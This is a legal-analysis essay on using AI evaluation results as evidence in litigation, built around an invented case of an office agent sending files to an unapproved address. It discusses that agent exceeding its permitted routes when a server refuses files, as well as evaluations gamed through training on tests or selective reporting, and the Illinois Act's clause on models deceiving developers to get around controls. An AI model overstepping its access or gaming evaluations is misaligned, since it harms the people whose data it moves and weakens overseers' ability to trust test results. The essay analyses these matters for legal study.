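A claimant sometimes doesn't need the statistics, depending on which defect they allege. If they say the agent should have had a block on transfers to unapproved addresses, and a working block would have stopped every such transfer, then proving that the agent sent the files to an unapproved address also proves that the missing block was a cause. The claimant still has to prove that the agent sent them, because the block would not have stopped an employee from copying the files from another machine.

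Suppose the claimant shows a 75 per cent probability that the agent sent the files and a 60 per cent probability that, if it did, the defect was a cause. Each is more likely than not, but the probability of the whole story is 0.75 × 0.60, or 45 per cent. Evidence scholars call this the conjunction paradox. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* argues that the law requires each element to meet the standard separately, so a court has no reason to compute the joint figure. Judges usually do instruct juries this way, but it means a developer can lose on a story that has a 45 per cent chance of being true.

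*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) suggests that courts could apply *res ipsa loquitur* to AI systems, which would help a claimant who cannot prove a specific fault. Under this doctrine, a court may presume that the defendant was careless if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only when someone in the defendant's position is negligent. In many states the jury may draw that inference but doesn't have to. Test results could help either side. If other developers' agents never send files out in the same 300 situations, the transfer looks like a sign of carelessness. If they all do so about 4 per cent of the time, the developer can say that careful companies have the same accidents, and the claimant would have to argue that the whole industry is careless.

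## Who holds the evaluation results, and how do they reach the court?

The claimant in the invented case has its own 400 runs, but the developer probably has far more. The developer may have tested the agent in thousands of scenarios before release, kept the transcripts, and logged customers' complaints afterwards. To use any of this, a claimant has to obtain it and then show that the rule against hearsay doesn't exclude it.

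### Hearsay

Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence defines hearsay as a statement that a person made outside the current trial and that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Rule 802 generally excludes hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. Suppose an engineer wrote in an email that the March release of an agent uploads files without asking. The email raises a hearsay problem if the claimant offers it to prove that the agent does this, but not if the claimant offers it only to prove notice, because the warning need not be correct for that purpose. Internal results and customer complaints are therefore easiest to use as proof of notice.

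The agent's actions in a test are not hearsay either, because an upload is an act and Rule 801 covers only assertions by a "person".

### System cards and internal emails

Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) exempts an opposing party's own statements from the hearsay rule, so a claimant suing a developer can offer the developer's system card against it. The rule also covers statements employees made about matters within their jobs while they worked there, so an engineer's email can be admitted even if the engineer was repeating a colleague's finding. California's rule is narrower and generally covers only employees with authority to speak for the company, who are usually senior. A federal judge in San Francisco might therefore admit an email that a state judge there would exclude.

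The developer cannot use this rule to offer its own system card. But if the claimant reads out a table of bad results from the card, Rule 106 lets the developer add any other parts that fairness requires, such as a note that the testers designed the scenarios to provoke failures.

The rule does not help a claimant who sues only the firm that used the agent, because the system card is then a statement by someone outside the case. Similarly, a METR report on Anthropic's models is METR's statement, so a claimant could use it against Anthropic under this rule only by showing that Anthropic endorsed the findings or authorised METR to speak for it.

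### Business records and government reports

Rule 803(6) admits records that an organisation makes during its regular activities, including records of opinions. An automated test that a developer runs on every new version fits this rule well, but a test that it commissions after an accident fits badly. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to let a railway use its late driver's account of a crossing accident, because such reports were mainly useful for litigation and not for running trains.

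Rule 803(8) covers public records. In civil cases it admits factual findings from "a legally authorized investigation" unless the opponent shows that they are untrustworthy. Prosecutors cannot use that part of the rule against a defendant. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), the Supreme Court held that such findings can include an investigator's opinions. The opinion in that case was about why a Navy training plane had crashed.

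Reports by UK AISI or its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could qualify. The developer could argue that an institute which tests models by agreement, without statutory powers, is not conducting a legally authorised investigation. A judge might answer that a government department needs no special statute to do research. Under the rule's official notes, a court may also consider the investigators' skill, promptness and motives, and whether they held a hearing. UK AISI should do well on skill. Its motives are open to question in its report on the 122 cyber runs, because AISI was running the agents when they went out of bounds.

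Public reports often repeat what other people said, and each layer of hearsay needs its own ground for admission. If an institute's report contains the developer's account of the instructions an agent received, the claimant can use that account against the developer, but the developer generally cannot use it in its own favour.

### An expert who relies on other people's tests

Under Rule 703, an expert may base an opinion on inadmissible material if experts in the field would reasonably rely on it. AI researchers routinely rely on published evaluations, so the claimant's expert could consider UK AISI's results without proving them separately. The expert usually cannot tell the jury the figures, because the judge must first find that their value in helping jurors assess the opinion substantially outweighs their prejudicial effect. This is close to the reverse of the Rule 403 test. An expert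 who merely repeats somebody else's conclusion is likely to be excluded, because the other side has nobody to question about the evaluation.

California's rule is different. In *People v. Sanchez* (2016), the state's Supreme Court held that experts may pass on general knowledge from their field, but may not present case-specific facts from hearsay as true. A published study of how language models behave under pressure would probably count as general knowledge, but a colleague's unpublished test of the agent in dispute is probably case-specific, so the colleague should testify.

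### Bellin's proposal

If the firm's office manager testifies that he described the incident to ChatGPT and it concluded that the agent took the files, his testimony resembles hearsay, except that ChatGPT is not a person. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, gives a similar example of a police officer who reports that ChatGPT identified the culprit. He proposes widening the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). The existing exceptions would then determine which statements are admitted. He thinks the rules already deal adequately with experts who use AI tools, and that the gap concerns ordinary witnesses.

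His proposal would affect a grading model's verdict that an answer was deceptive and the agent's own explanation of why it sent a file, but not the 12 transfers, because they are acts. A claimant might offer the agent's explanation against the developer as an opposing party's statement, and the judge would have to decide whether a program can speak for a company as an employee does.

One difficulty with this approach, raised on the law school blog Haub Advocacy, is that most hearsay exceptions assume a human speaker. Courts admit excited utterances, for example, because they presume the speaker was too startled to invent a story, and an AI system does not get startled. This objection is weaker for business records, where the law relies on an organisation's routine as much as on the speaker's state of mind. The exceptions would still need substantial rewriting to test what matters about a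 grading model, such as its error rate.

Roth argues in *Machine Testimony* that courts have treated machine output inconsistently, sometimes as hearsay, sometimes as a physical exhibit and sometimes as a method behind an expert's opinion. Her later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, groups machine output with information from animals and absent speakers, because cross-examination cannot expose the flaws in any of them. On that view, a claimant most needs a chance to test the machine.

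In English criminal trials, if a machine's statement of fact depends on information that a person supplied, the party offering it must prove that the information was accurate, under section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. HKU Law's *Shilun Zhou on Whether chatbot-generated opinion can be trusted* (2026) introduces an article that applies the Act's hearsay rule to chatbots. Section 129 suits a breathalyser with a typed-in setting better than a language model trained on billions of pages.

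### Asking the developer for its results

American litigants get documents from each other before trial through discovery. In federal court, a party can request anything relevant to a claim or defence if the request is proportionate to the needs of the case. It can also ask to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" the other side's electronic material, which gives the claimant a basis for asking to run the March release. If the developer is not a party, the claimant needs a subpoena, and courts protect non-parties more than parties.

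Developers can refuse disclosure on many grounds. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reviews disputes over access to AI and older automated systems. Some companies argued that the other side did not need the material because a general description of the system or the company's own studies would be enough, or because the software played only a minor part. UnitedHealth, for instance, said that a tool for predicting patients' care needs only guided its doctors. Other companies cited trade secrets, users' privacy or the cost of producing the material.

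Cen and colleagues describe a circular problem in which claimants need inside information to justify a request for inside information. They call the result the "privatization of proof". Their cases are illustrations, not a random sample, and some claimants got what they asked for. In a suit over Idaho's software for setting disabled people's care budgets, the court ordered the state to hand over the training data and the weight the formula gave to each factor.

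The wording of a request for evaluation results can matter a great deal, as *Mobley v. Workday* shows. The plaintiffs, who say that Workday's software for screening job applicants discriminates, asked for the data the company had used to evaluate it. Workday answered that no such data existed because the tool was "an algorithm, not a model". The plaintiffs pointed to a company fact sheet that mentioned statistical tests for bias, but the court accepted Workday's answer. A claimant should therefore ask for every record of anyone running the agent on artificial or replayed tasks, whatever the company calls the exercise.

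The plaintiffs in *Mobley* also wanted records of how real applicants had fared. Workday said the records belonged to the employers, and the employers sent the plaintiffs back to Workday, whose servers held the data. The same could happen with the records of an agent that runs on a developer's servers for a customer.

### TrueAllele

Courts have argued longest about TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Its maker, Cybergenetics, treats the source code as a trade secret. Cen and colleagues found 24 criminal cases in which defendants sought the code, and courts declined to order its disclosure in 21 of them.

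The pattern barely depended on which test the court used for expert evidence. Courts using Frye or Georgia's similar rule refused in 16 of 17 cases, and state courts using Daubert refused in all three. The count is limited evidence about AI developers, because every case concerned one company's product and later judges often relied on earlier rulings.

In *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), a California Court of Appeal case known as *Chubbs*, prosecutors had charged Martell Chubbs with a 1977 murder. One laboratory estimated that about one in 10,000 African Americans had the matching DNA profile. The TrueAllele software calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. The trial judge ordered the prosecution to produce the software's code and excluded the TrueAllele results when the prosecution refused.

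The appeal court reversed the order because Chubbs had not shown specifically that the code was relevant and necessary. His expert had called access essential without explaining what he would do with it. The defence already had manuals, patents and articles, and Cybergenetics had offered to run the program on a limited set of data from the defence.

*Chubbs* is unpublished, so California lawyers generally cannot cite it. But the court took its test from *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), a civil case they can cite. Plaintiffs in the coordinated San Francisco suits who ask OpenAI for trade secrets will probably face that test.

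Six years later, the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), ordered Cybergenetics' code produced in a murder case. Pickett's expert had reviewed similar programs and explained in detail what he would look for. The court noted that after a federal judge released the code of FST, a New York City DNA program, reviewers found that it did not work as intended, although prosecutors had used it in thousands of cases. The court also mentioned errors in another program, STRmix, though STRmix (2021) disputes some of what outside groups told the court about the program.

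The New Jersey judges said a court should weigh whether the request has a rational basis (including expert support), how specific the request is, how to protect the company's secrets, and anything particular to the case. Their order included records of testing, bug reports and change logs, which for an AI agent would mean internal evaluations and version history. In 2018 the California Court of Appeal reached the opposite result on similar material, ordering a trial judge to deny a request for STRmix's code and its developer's internal validation studies (Justia's *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)*).

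A claimant suing over an AI agent may do better than these defendants by asking to run the agent instead of asking for its source code. Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, point out that reading source code reveals little about how often a program is wrong. They would let the defence choose test inputs that resemble its own case. Source code reveals even less about a language model, whose behaviour comes mostly from training and not from instructions a programmer wrote. Letting the claimant run the agent also gives away fewer secrets than handing over its code.

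### A test for deciding what to hand over

Cen and colleagues propose a test that judges could use in these disputes. The judge first compares what each side has. The request fails if the claimant could prove the claim without more access, or could not prove it even with everything the developer has. In the invented case, the request could fail on the second ground, since the developer may know no more than the claimant about that night. The claimant should reply that it has to show only what probably happened, and that tests of the agent would help to interpret traces such as the destination of the files.

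The judge then compares the ratio of benefit to risk for the requested access with the ratio for the minimum access needed to reproduce the basis of the claim. The request passes if its ratio is at least as high. Benefit is roughly what it would cost the claimant to get equivalent access some other way, and risk is the developer's likely loss from granting it. Suppose the minimum is permission to run the March release, with a benefit of $300,000 and a risk of $30,000, a ratio of 10. A request for the transcripts of the developer's file-transfer tests might have a benefit of $200,000 and a risk of $10,000, so it would pass with a ratio of 20. A request for a copy of the model itself might have a benefit of $50 million and a risk of $100 million, so it would fail with a ratio of 0.5.

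Finally, the developer can offer a substitute for the material it withholds, such as supervised testing, if the substitute serves the claimant's purpose equally well. It can even accept an instruction that lets the jury assume the withheld material would have hurt its case.

The test's weak point is its definition of benefit, because evidence that is expensive to copy would score high even if it were useless as proof. Cen and colleagues chose this measure because nobody can know in advance how much a piece of evidence will help. A judge could start from the minimum that the claim requires, as they propose, and leave out the arithmetic.

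Trade secrets rarely justify refusing all disclosure, since a court can limit access to lawyers and approved experts. The conditions of access have to be workable, however. According to Cen and colleagues, Cybergenetics wanted Pickett's side to take handwritten notes under video surveillance and accept automatic liability of $1 million. AI developers have a concern that Cybergenetics did not. If test scenarios leak onto the web, later models may learn from them, and the test loses its value. A protective order can address that too.

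### Versions that no longer exist

Access to a model is of little use if the developer has deleted the version at issue. In *Pickett*, all the validation studies the state relied on predated the version of TrueAllele used on the evidence. AI developers replace their models far more often than TrueAllele was updated.

A party that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if it carelessly loses electronic information that cannot be replaced, the judge can order measures to cure the harm to the other side. The judge can also tell jurors to assume that the lost information was unfavourable, but only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. A developer that retires an old version of its system on its normal schedule will usually avoid that instruction, unless it already knew about the claim.

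The claimant should therefore write to the developer soon after the incident, naming the version and asking the developer to keep the model, its instructions, its safeguard settings and its activity records. The duty to keep evidence applies to both sides, so if the claimant is the firm and it deleted its own logs after deciding to sue, the developer can ask for the same penalties.

The New York Times' suit against OpenAI shows how delay can lead to the loss of evidence. Cen and colleagues report that the newspapers learned in November 2024, nearly a year after the Times sued, that OpenAI had not been preserving records of ChatGPT's output. A judge ordered it to do so in May 2025. OpenAI objected, citing users' privacy, and the parties later agreed to a narrower arrangement. In December 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised records.

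### Tests commissioned by lawyers

Workday also withheld audits of its software, claiming attorney-client privilege and work-product protection because its in-house lawyers had directed the audits. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and work-product protection covers material prepared for litigation. Workday argued that the data was protected too, since lawyers had chosen which fields to include. The court asked for more argument on the point.

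Privilege protects what a client tells a lawyer, but it does not hide the underlying facts. A company cannot make its ordinary safety tests secret by copying its lawyers on the results. If a developer needed the results to decide whether to release an agent, it would have trouble showing that it ran the tests to get legal advice. A law firm that hires testers after a customer threatens to sue has a much stronger claim to protection. Even then, a court can order disclosure of factual work product if the claimant has a substantial need for it and cannot get an equivalent without undue hardship. A claimant would have a good argument for disclosure if the tested version had been deleted, since nobody could repeat the runs.

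Claimants benefit from secrecy as well. Federal rules usually protect the work of an expert whom a party consults but does not call as a witness from disclosure. A claimant could hire four testers, find that three saw no transfers and call only the fourth, and the developer might never learn of the others. Exchanging test plans early, as in the Getty case, reduces this risk. A judge could also ask the testifying expert whether anyone ran other tests, though the expert may not know.

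### Repairs after the incident

Rule 407 bars a party from using later safety measures to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. These would include retraining the model to stop unauthorised uploads, adding a line to its instructions or turning on an upload monitor. The claimant can still use the change for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the developer denies it.

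The rule protects only changes made after the harm. If the developer fixed the fault in May and the firm's files disappeared in June because it was still using the March release, the claimant can tell the jury about the fix. Developers also retrain models regularly for reasons unrelated to any accident. The rule's wording does not require a safety motive, so a routine update that happened to reduce uploads is arguably covered.

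In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), a federal appeals court held that the rule excludes repairs but not the post-incident tests and reports that lead to them, and most federal courts take that view. If the developer tests the March release after the incident and finds that it uploads files, the claimant can probably use the result, unless it is privileged. It is less clear whether the claimant can use a test confirming that the June release no longer uploads files, because that result reveals the repair. A judge might exclude it or have the parties remove the references to the change.

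The claimant can avoid the problem by relying on its own tester's comparison of the system with a version that stops when a server refuses a file, because Rule 407 does not cover that comparison. If the developer offers clean runs of the June release as evidence about the March release, it loses much of the rule's protection, because the claimant must then be free to explain what changed.

California's state courts give developers less protection. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that its version of the rule does not apply to strict liability claims, in which plaintiffs can recover for a defective product without proving carelessness. If a court accepts that ChatGPT is a product, plaintiffs in the San Francisco suits could use OpenAI's later changes to help prove a defect, while the Soelberg estate, in federal court, generally could not.

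If courts admit later tests as evidence, developers have a reason not to run them. In the Idaho case, the state's lawyers advised it to stop all testing and improvement of the budget software during the suit. Rule 407 would have protected the improvements, but the tests needed to identify them could have become evidence.

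## Can a developer use good results to show its system is safe?

A developer whose agent did well in testing will want to tell the jury. Manufacturers in product cases similarly ask to tell jurors that a machine had never hurt anyone before. The conditions judges set for allowing that evidence also suit AI evaluations well.

### A record without accidents

If a press has run in 500 factories for 20 years without crushing a hand, its design is probably not very dangerous. But a manufacturer that never asked its customers about injuries can also truthfully testify that it knows of none. Some courts used to exclude such testimony altogether for this reason. Most courts now admit it if the manufacturer first lays a foundation by proving the facts that make the testimony informative.

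In *Forrest v. Beloit* (2005), a paper-mill worker injured by a machine lost at trial after the jury heard that the machine had no record of accidents. The federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware ordered a new trial because the manufacturer had not laid a proper foundation for this evidence. The manufacturer needed to show that the record came from nearly identical machines in similar use, how many it had sold and how much customers had used them, and that it would probably have heard about an accident.

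For software, the hardest requirement to meet is showing that the maker would have heard about any harm. A crushed hand leads to an ambulance, an insurance claim and usually a letter to the manufacturer, but an office may never notice that a file went to the wrong address. Suppose 10,000 firms run an agent every night for 180 nights and nobody complains. If customers reported every unauthorised file transfer, those 1.8 million sessions would put the rate below about one in 600,000, using the shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of trials. If they reported only one transfer in 100, the lack of complaints would give only as much evidence as 18,000 fully reported sessions. The true rate could then be as high as one in 6,000, or 300 transfers. The developer should therefore explain how it would have found out, for example by showing that its servers log every upload and that somebody reads the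 logs.

A developer that claims a clean record also gives the other side a right to rebut the claim. A judge may then admit a customer's complaint to contradict the developer, even if the judge would otherwise have excluded it as too different from the claimant's incident. A developer with a few vague complaints on file might do better not to mention its record.

### Laying the foundation for a clean evaluation

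In the invented case, the developer's original 1,000 runs fail the similarity requirement because they used a later version of the agent with outside addresses blocked. A repeat on the March release with the addresses open, in which the agent sent no files out, would pass more easily, but the judge should still ask how often the test created the situation in dispute. The claimant says that the agent looks for another route when the approved server refuses its files. If the server refused them in only 20 of the 1,000 runs, the developer has tested the alleged defect only 20 times. An agent that sent files out in 3.7 per cent of such failures, the rate the claimant's tester found, would make no transfers in 20 failures about 47 per cent of the time, so the developer's result would not contradict the claimant's.

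The count should also exclude runs in which the agent refused the job or crashed, because the agent had no opportunity to misbehave in them.

A test can give better evidence than a sales record that a failure would have been noticed, because the tester controls the surroundings, but only if the detector works. A script that monitors only the file-copying tool will miss an agent that pastes a file's contents into a web form. The tester can check the script by instructing the agent to make 50 transfers by different routes and counting how many the script catches. Testers can similarly plant lies or threats to measure how many bad answers a grading model misses.

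### Denying the act, the defect or the carelessness

A developer needs different evidence to prove that the agent did not send the files at issue, that the agent is not defective, and that the company took reasonable care.

If a developer denies that its agent leaked files, a clean pass rate is weak evidence for the denial. An agent that leaks files one night in a thousand would pass nearly every short test, and the case is in court because something unusual happened. Better evidence would come from rerunning that night's job with the same instructions, or from showing that the agent's known lapses look different from this one. For example, if the agent always sends stray files to one file-sharing site and these went to another, that difference supports the denial. A permission record proving that the agent could not reach the address at all would be stronger evidence than any number of clean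 runs.

The defect question concerns the product's design, so evidence of general behaviour is much more relevant to it. In California the developer may have to supply such evidence. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer can be required to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If the San Francisco courts treat ChatGPT as a product, OpenAI will need to do more than criticise the plaintiffs' tests. The best evidence would be rates of harmful behaviour measured on replayed real use, together with the rates for a safer alternative.

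Evaluations can also measure how much less useful the alternative would be. Suppose a version that stops at every server error finishes 82 per cent of jobs and the existing version finishes 97 per cent. Jurors could then weigh the 15 extra unfinished jobs in every 100 against the transfers that the safer version would prevent. Without such figures, the claimant can describe the safer version as if it had no drawbacks.

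Reasonable care concerns what the developer did before the harm, so a test can help the developer even if its result turned out to be wrong. The useful evidence is the test plan, the dates, the names of the people who reviewed the results, and what they changed after a bad one. This evidence must also relate to the danger in dispute. A long section on biological weapons in a system card proves little about the developer's care with customers' files. A developer also cannot rely entirely on having run the same tests as its competitors. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for going to sea without working radios, although few tugs carried them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

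Careful testing may be irrelevant in strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of evidence that a scaffold met industry and government standards. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), California's Supreme Court let jurors hear about industry practice where it was relevant to the balance of a product's risks and benefits. Neither case concerned a company's own tests, but a developer could probably show a jury more of its testing record in California than in Pennsylvania.

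In California, a developer also cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI must have acted on its own because nothing in testing predicted the harm. According to the law firm Metaverse Law, AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a lawsuit on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Pillsbury lists the statute's effective date as 1 January 2026. The developer can still argue that the AI did not cause the loss or that nobody could have foreseen it, and good test results are relevant to both arguments.

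### Good results that carry a warning

Suppose a developer's report states that its agent made no unauthorised file transfers in 1,000 runs, and a footnote adds that the network blocked 40 attempts. The result supports the developer's defence, but the footnote shows that the developer knew before release that the agent tries to send files out. If the developer then sold the agent without the block, the report would help the claimant more than the developer.

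A general caution damages a developer's case less than a specific one. OpenAI's statement about GPT-6 Astra, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, applies to every tested system, so it does not give notice of any particular danger. A specific caution, such as "we did not test what happens when the server is down", shows that the developer knew about the gap. If the developer closed the gap within a month, it has excellent evidence of care, but if it did nothing, the caution is strong evidence for the claimant.

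This could tempt companies to leave cautions out, which would be risky because the omission can itself be grounds for a complaint, especially where a state sues over advertising. Illinois's new AI statute, for example, forbids developers of the largest models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Cautions also make a report more believable, and an expert who volunteers the limits of a test is much harder to cross-examine than one who has to admit them.

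### Objections to the developer's own tests

The claimant's lawyer will first ask how many tests the developer ran and didn't report. Suppose the agent's true rate of unauthorised transfers is 0.3 per cent. A batch of 300 runs has about a 41 per cent chance of containing none. If the developer runs five batches, it has about a 93 per cent chance of getting at least one clean batch, which it could show the jury without falsifying anything. The 1,500 runs together would typically contain four or five unauthorised transfers.

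Registering a test in advance is a good answer to this. Before the first run, the developer would file the scenarios, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the exact version of the agent with an outside body, or give them to the other side, as the parties did in the Getty case. A company could still abuse registration by trying out several tests privately and registering the one it expects to pass, so the court should also see a log of every run on that version. Privilege will not usually protect the other runs, because a party that offers its favourable tests as proof of care generally cannot keep unfavourable tests on the same subject secret.

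The developer also chooses the scenarios, and even honest testers tend to write scenarios about failures the company has already thought of. Bringing in an outside evaluator such as METR or UK AISI helps, but the evaluator may depend on the developer for access, time and sometimes money, and the developer may decide which version of the system it tests. An independent report that gives only a pass rate leaves most of the claimant's questions unanswered.

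Training on the test is harder to spot. A developer that finds a bad answer in a scenario may train the model on similar scenarios until the answer improves. The model may then behave well in those scenarios but no better in new situations. The best check is to write new scenarios of the same kind after training has finished. If the model passes 99 per cent of the old scenarios but 90 per cent of the new ones, the old pass rate is an unreliable measure of how it behaves.

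A developer may test a system with a safeguard such as an upload monitor turned on, but sell that safeguard as an optional extra. Good results would then not show that the system is safe without it. Configuration records should show whether the tested system had the same safeguards as the one sold.

Raw transcripts would do more than any other disclosure to answer these objections. They let the claimant's expert regrade the runs, count refusals, and look for attempts that failed. A protective order can keep the scenarios confidential. Without the transcripts, a summary of the developer's own clean runs deserves little weight and arguably shouldn't be admitted under Rule 702. The developer will normally need an expert anyway, since the hearsay rule usually keeps it from offering its own report.

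### What the state statutes do

States have begun to regulate the testing and auditing of AI, but complying with the four statutes below gives developers very little protection in court.

| Statute | Presumption or defence for a developer in a private lawsuit | Rule on using a test or audit in court |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | None | A qualifying audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| California AB 1405 | None | None |
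| Illinois SB 315 | None | None |
| Texas HB 149 | None; it has both for cases that the attorney general brings under the Act | None |

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set up, by 2028, a scheme for approving independent organisations that assess AI risks. In lawsuits alleging that a defendant's development, modification or use of AI caused harm, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the statute is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" (enacted text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

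Earlier drafts would have given developers much more protection. According to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one draft made certification by an approved body an affirmative defence to claims for injury or property damage, so a certified developer could have won on that ground alone. The next draft reduced this to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which would have required the jury to assume that a certified developer was careful unless the claimant proved otherwise. The legislature removed both provisions, which makes it difficult for a developer to argue that "relevant" should work like a presumption.

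What remains is close to the ordinary American rule that compliance with a safety standard counts in a defendant's favour but doesn't decide the case. The clause refers only to the fact that somebody performed an audit, so a claimant can also use it for an audit that went badly. Relevant evidence can still be inadmissible, and the clause does not mention hearsay, expert evidence or unfair prejudice. Until the agency identifies standards, developers will have trouble showing that any audit qualifies.

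Under the same section, nobody is liable solely for failing to meet one of these standards, and developers do not have to commission an audit. The word "solely" means that a claimant could still cite a missed standard alongside other evidence.

*California AB 1405.* The companion statute creates a public registry of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars anyone unregistered from selling audits of the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains no presumption, defence or rule on use in court, but it could still affect litigation indirectly. Auditors must describe the limits of each audit, including any material gaps in their access, and keep the documents behind their results for at least 10 years. They may not audit their own work, or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. A claimant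 could use all of this to question a favourable audit. An expert who tests an agent only for a lawsuit probably isn't conducting a covered audit and wouldn't need to register, but a judge could use the independence rules to question that expert.

Illinois SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits start in 2028 under the Senate's text (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no later amendment, and the House passed the bill by 110 votes to none.

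A developer that follows a designated federal standard counts as complying with the Illinois Act, but this protects it only from penalties under the Act. The Act gives private claimants no right to sue over violations, and it expressly preserves rights and remedies under other law. A clean audit is therefore no defence to a negligence or product claim. It may not even be relevant to most such claims, because the auditor checks whether the developer followed its published procedures for catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The audit does not cover whether an office agent leaks files, for example.

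The Illinois Act requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, but only if this happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The Act thus treats provoked misconduct differently from unprovoked misconduct. A developer might cite that distinction when a claimant offers results from scenarios written to make an agent misbehave, but a reporting duty is a poor guide to what evidence a jury may hear.

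Illinois also lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and copying. This protects trade secrets, but there may be no transcripts outside the company when a claimant challenges the audit.

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) is the only one of the four with a presumption of reasonable care. The presumption applies whether or not the defendant tested anything, and it covers only the care "required under this chapter". The attorney general enforces the chapter, which gives private claimants no right to sue. The presumption should therefore not apply when someone sues a developer for ordinary negligence in Texas. Most of the Act's prohibitions, such as the ban on developing AI that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, also depend on intent, so it is unclear what effect a presumption of care would have.

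The Act's protection for testing matters more. A defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation through testing, including red-team testing, in which people attack a system to find its faults. This gives developers a reason to look for problems. But the clause does not mention repair, so read literally it would also protect a company that found a violation and left it in place. A separate provision gives companies 60 days after the attorney general's notice to cure a violation, and a court could infer from it that the legislature expected them to fix what they found.

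## How does the law treat propensity evidence about people?

Rule 404 generally bars evidence of a person's propensities, but American law has long let criminal defendants call friends to testify that they are honest. A developer who shows a jury its clean test runs is doing something similar. The rule has other large exceptions, and it has little effect when a judge sets bail, passes sentence or decides whether to confine someone as dangerous. Courts have spent decades weighing offender profiles, personality tests and predictions of violence, and some of that experience is discouraging.

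### A defendant's good character

Only the defendant can first raise the subject of his good character. His witnesses may report his reputation or give their opinion of him, but they usually cannot describe particular good deeds.

A criminal defendant who calls witnesses to his good reputation risks having them questioned about his past. In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), the defendant was on trial for bribing a federal tax agent, and the prosecutor asked his reputation witnesses whether they had heard of his arrest 27 years earlier for receiving stolen goods. The Supreme Court allowed the question, because a witness who vouches for someone's reputation should know what people say about him. A developer who cites its system's clean record takes the same risk, but the claimant in an AI case doesn't have to wait for the developer to do so before offering evidence of the system's past behaviour.

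Under section 103 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, the issues at an English criminal trial can now include whether the defendant has a propensity to commit offences of the kind charged, and a prosecutor may prove it with earlier convictions. In *R v Hanson* (2005), the Court of Appeal warned that a single conviction will often not show a propensity unless the earlier conduct was unusual. An AI test result has a different weakness, because the conduct may have recurred many times but in only one kind of situation.

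### Sexual offences

In 1994 Congress added three rules that let propensity evidence into federal trials. Rule 413 allows a jury to hear that a defendant accused of sexual assault committed other sexual assaults, and to use that evidence for any relevant purpose, including to show propensity. Rule 414 does the same for child molestation, and Rule 415 extends both to civil suits. The other acts need not have led to a conviction, and the judge can still exclude evidence of them under Rule 403. Supporters argued that these cases often depend on one person's word against another's. The Judicial Conference, the federal judges' policy body, urged Congress to reconsider.

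The usual criticism of propensity evidence is that most offenders don't reoffend. According to Slobogin (2025), in *Proving the Future in Criminal Cases*, predicting that no member of a group such as sex offenders or released prisoners would commit another violent crime would be wrong only 5 to 20 per cent of the time. That matters a great deal to a judge deciding whether to lock someone up to prevent a future crime. But a trial about a past act compares the defendant with the other people who might have done it, as with the agent and the employee. If one past offender in ten would commit the act and one other person in 1,000 would, the defendant's history multiplies the odds that he did it by 100, even though nine past offenders in ten would not commit it.

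Rule 415 lets a civil plaintiff prove a disputed act by proving other acts of the same kind, which is the closest American law comes to what the claimant in the invented case wants. Congress had to enact the rule, and it covers only sexual offences. A claimant suing over an AI agent can probably use such evidence without a special rule, because Rule 404's ban on propensity evidence covers only persons.

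### Hearings about the future

At bail, sentencing and civil commitment hearings, courts often have to decide whether a person is dangerous, so a bar on propensity evidence would make no sense. Other safeguards are also weak at these hearings. Slobogin notes that a federal statute exempts pretrial detention hearings from the rules of evidence, that a federal appeals court has refused to apply the *Daubert* test at capital sentencing, and that courts apply evidence rules loosely when they commit people to psychiatric hospitals. The standard of proof is also lower than at a criminal trial. He finds this hard to defend, because *Daubert* was a suit about money and people can lose their liberty at these hearings.

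Slobogin would require an expert on dangerousness to address what harm the person may do, over what period, and whether anything short of confinement would prevent it. Many risk tools fail on the first two. Some count any new crime, including minor ones, or treat a simple assault as violence. Many predict behaviour over two years or more, while a federal defendant should normally wait no more than about 100 days for trial.

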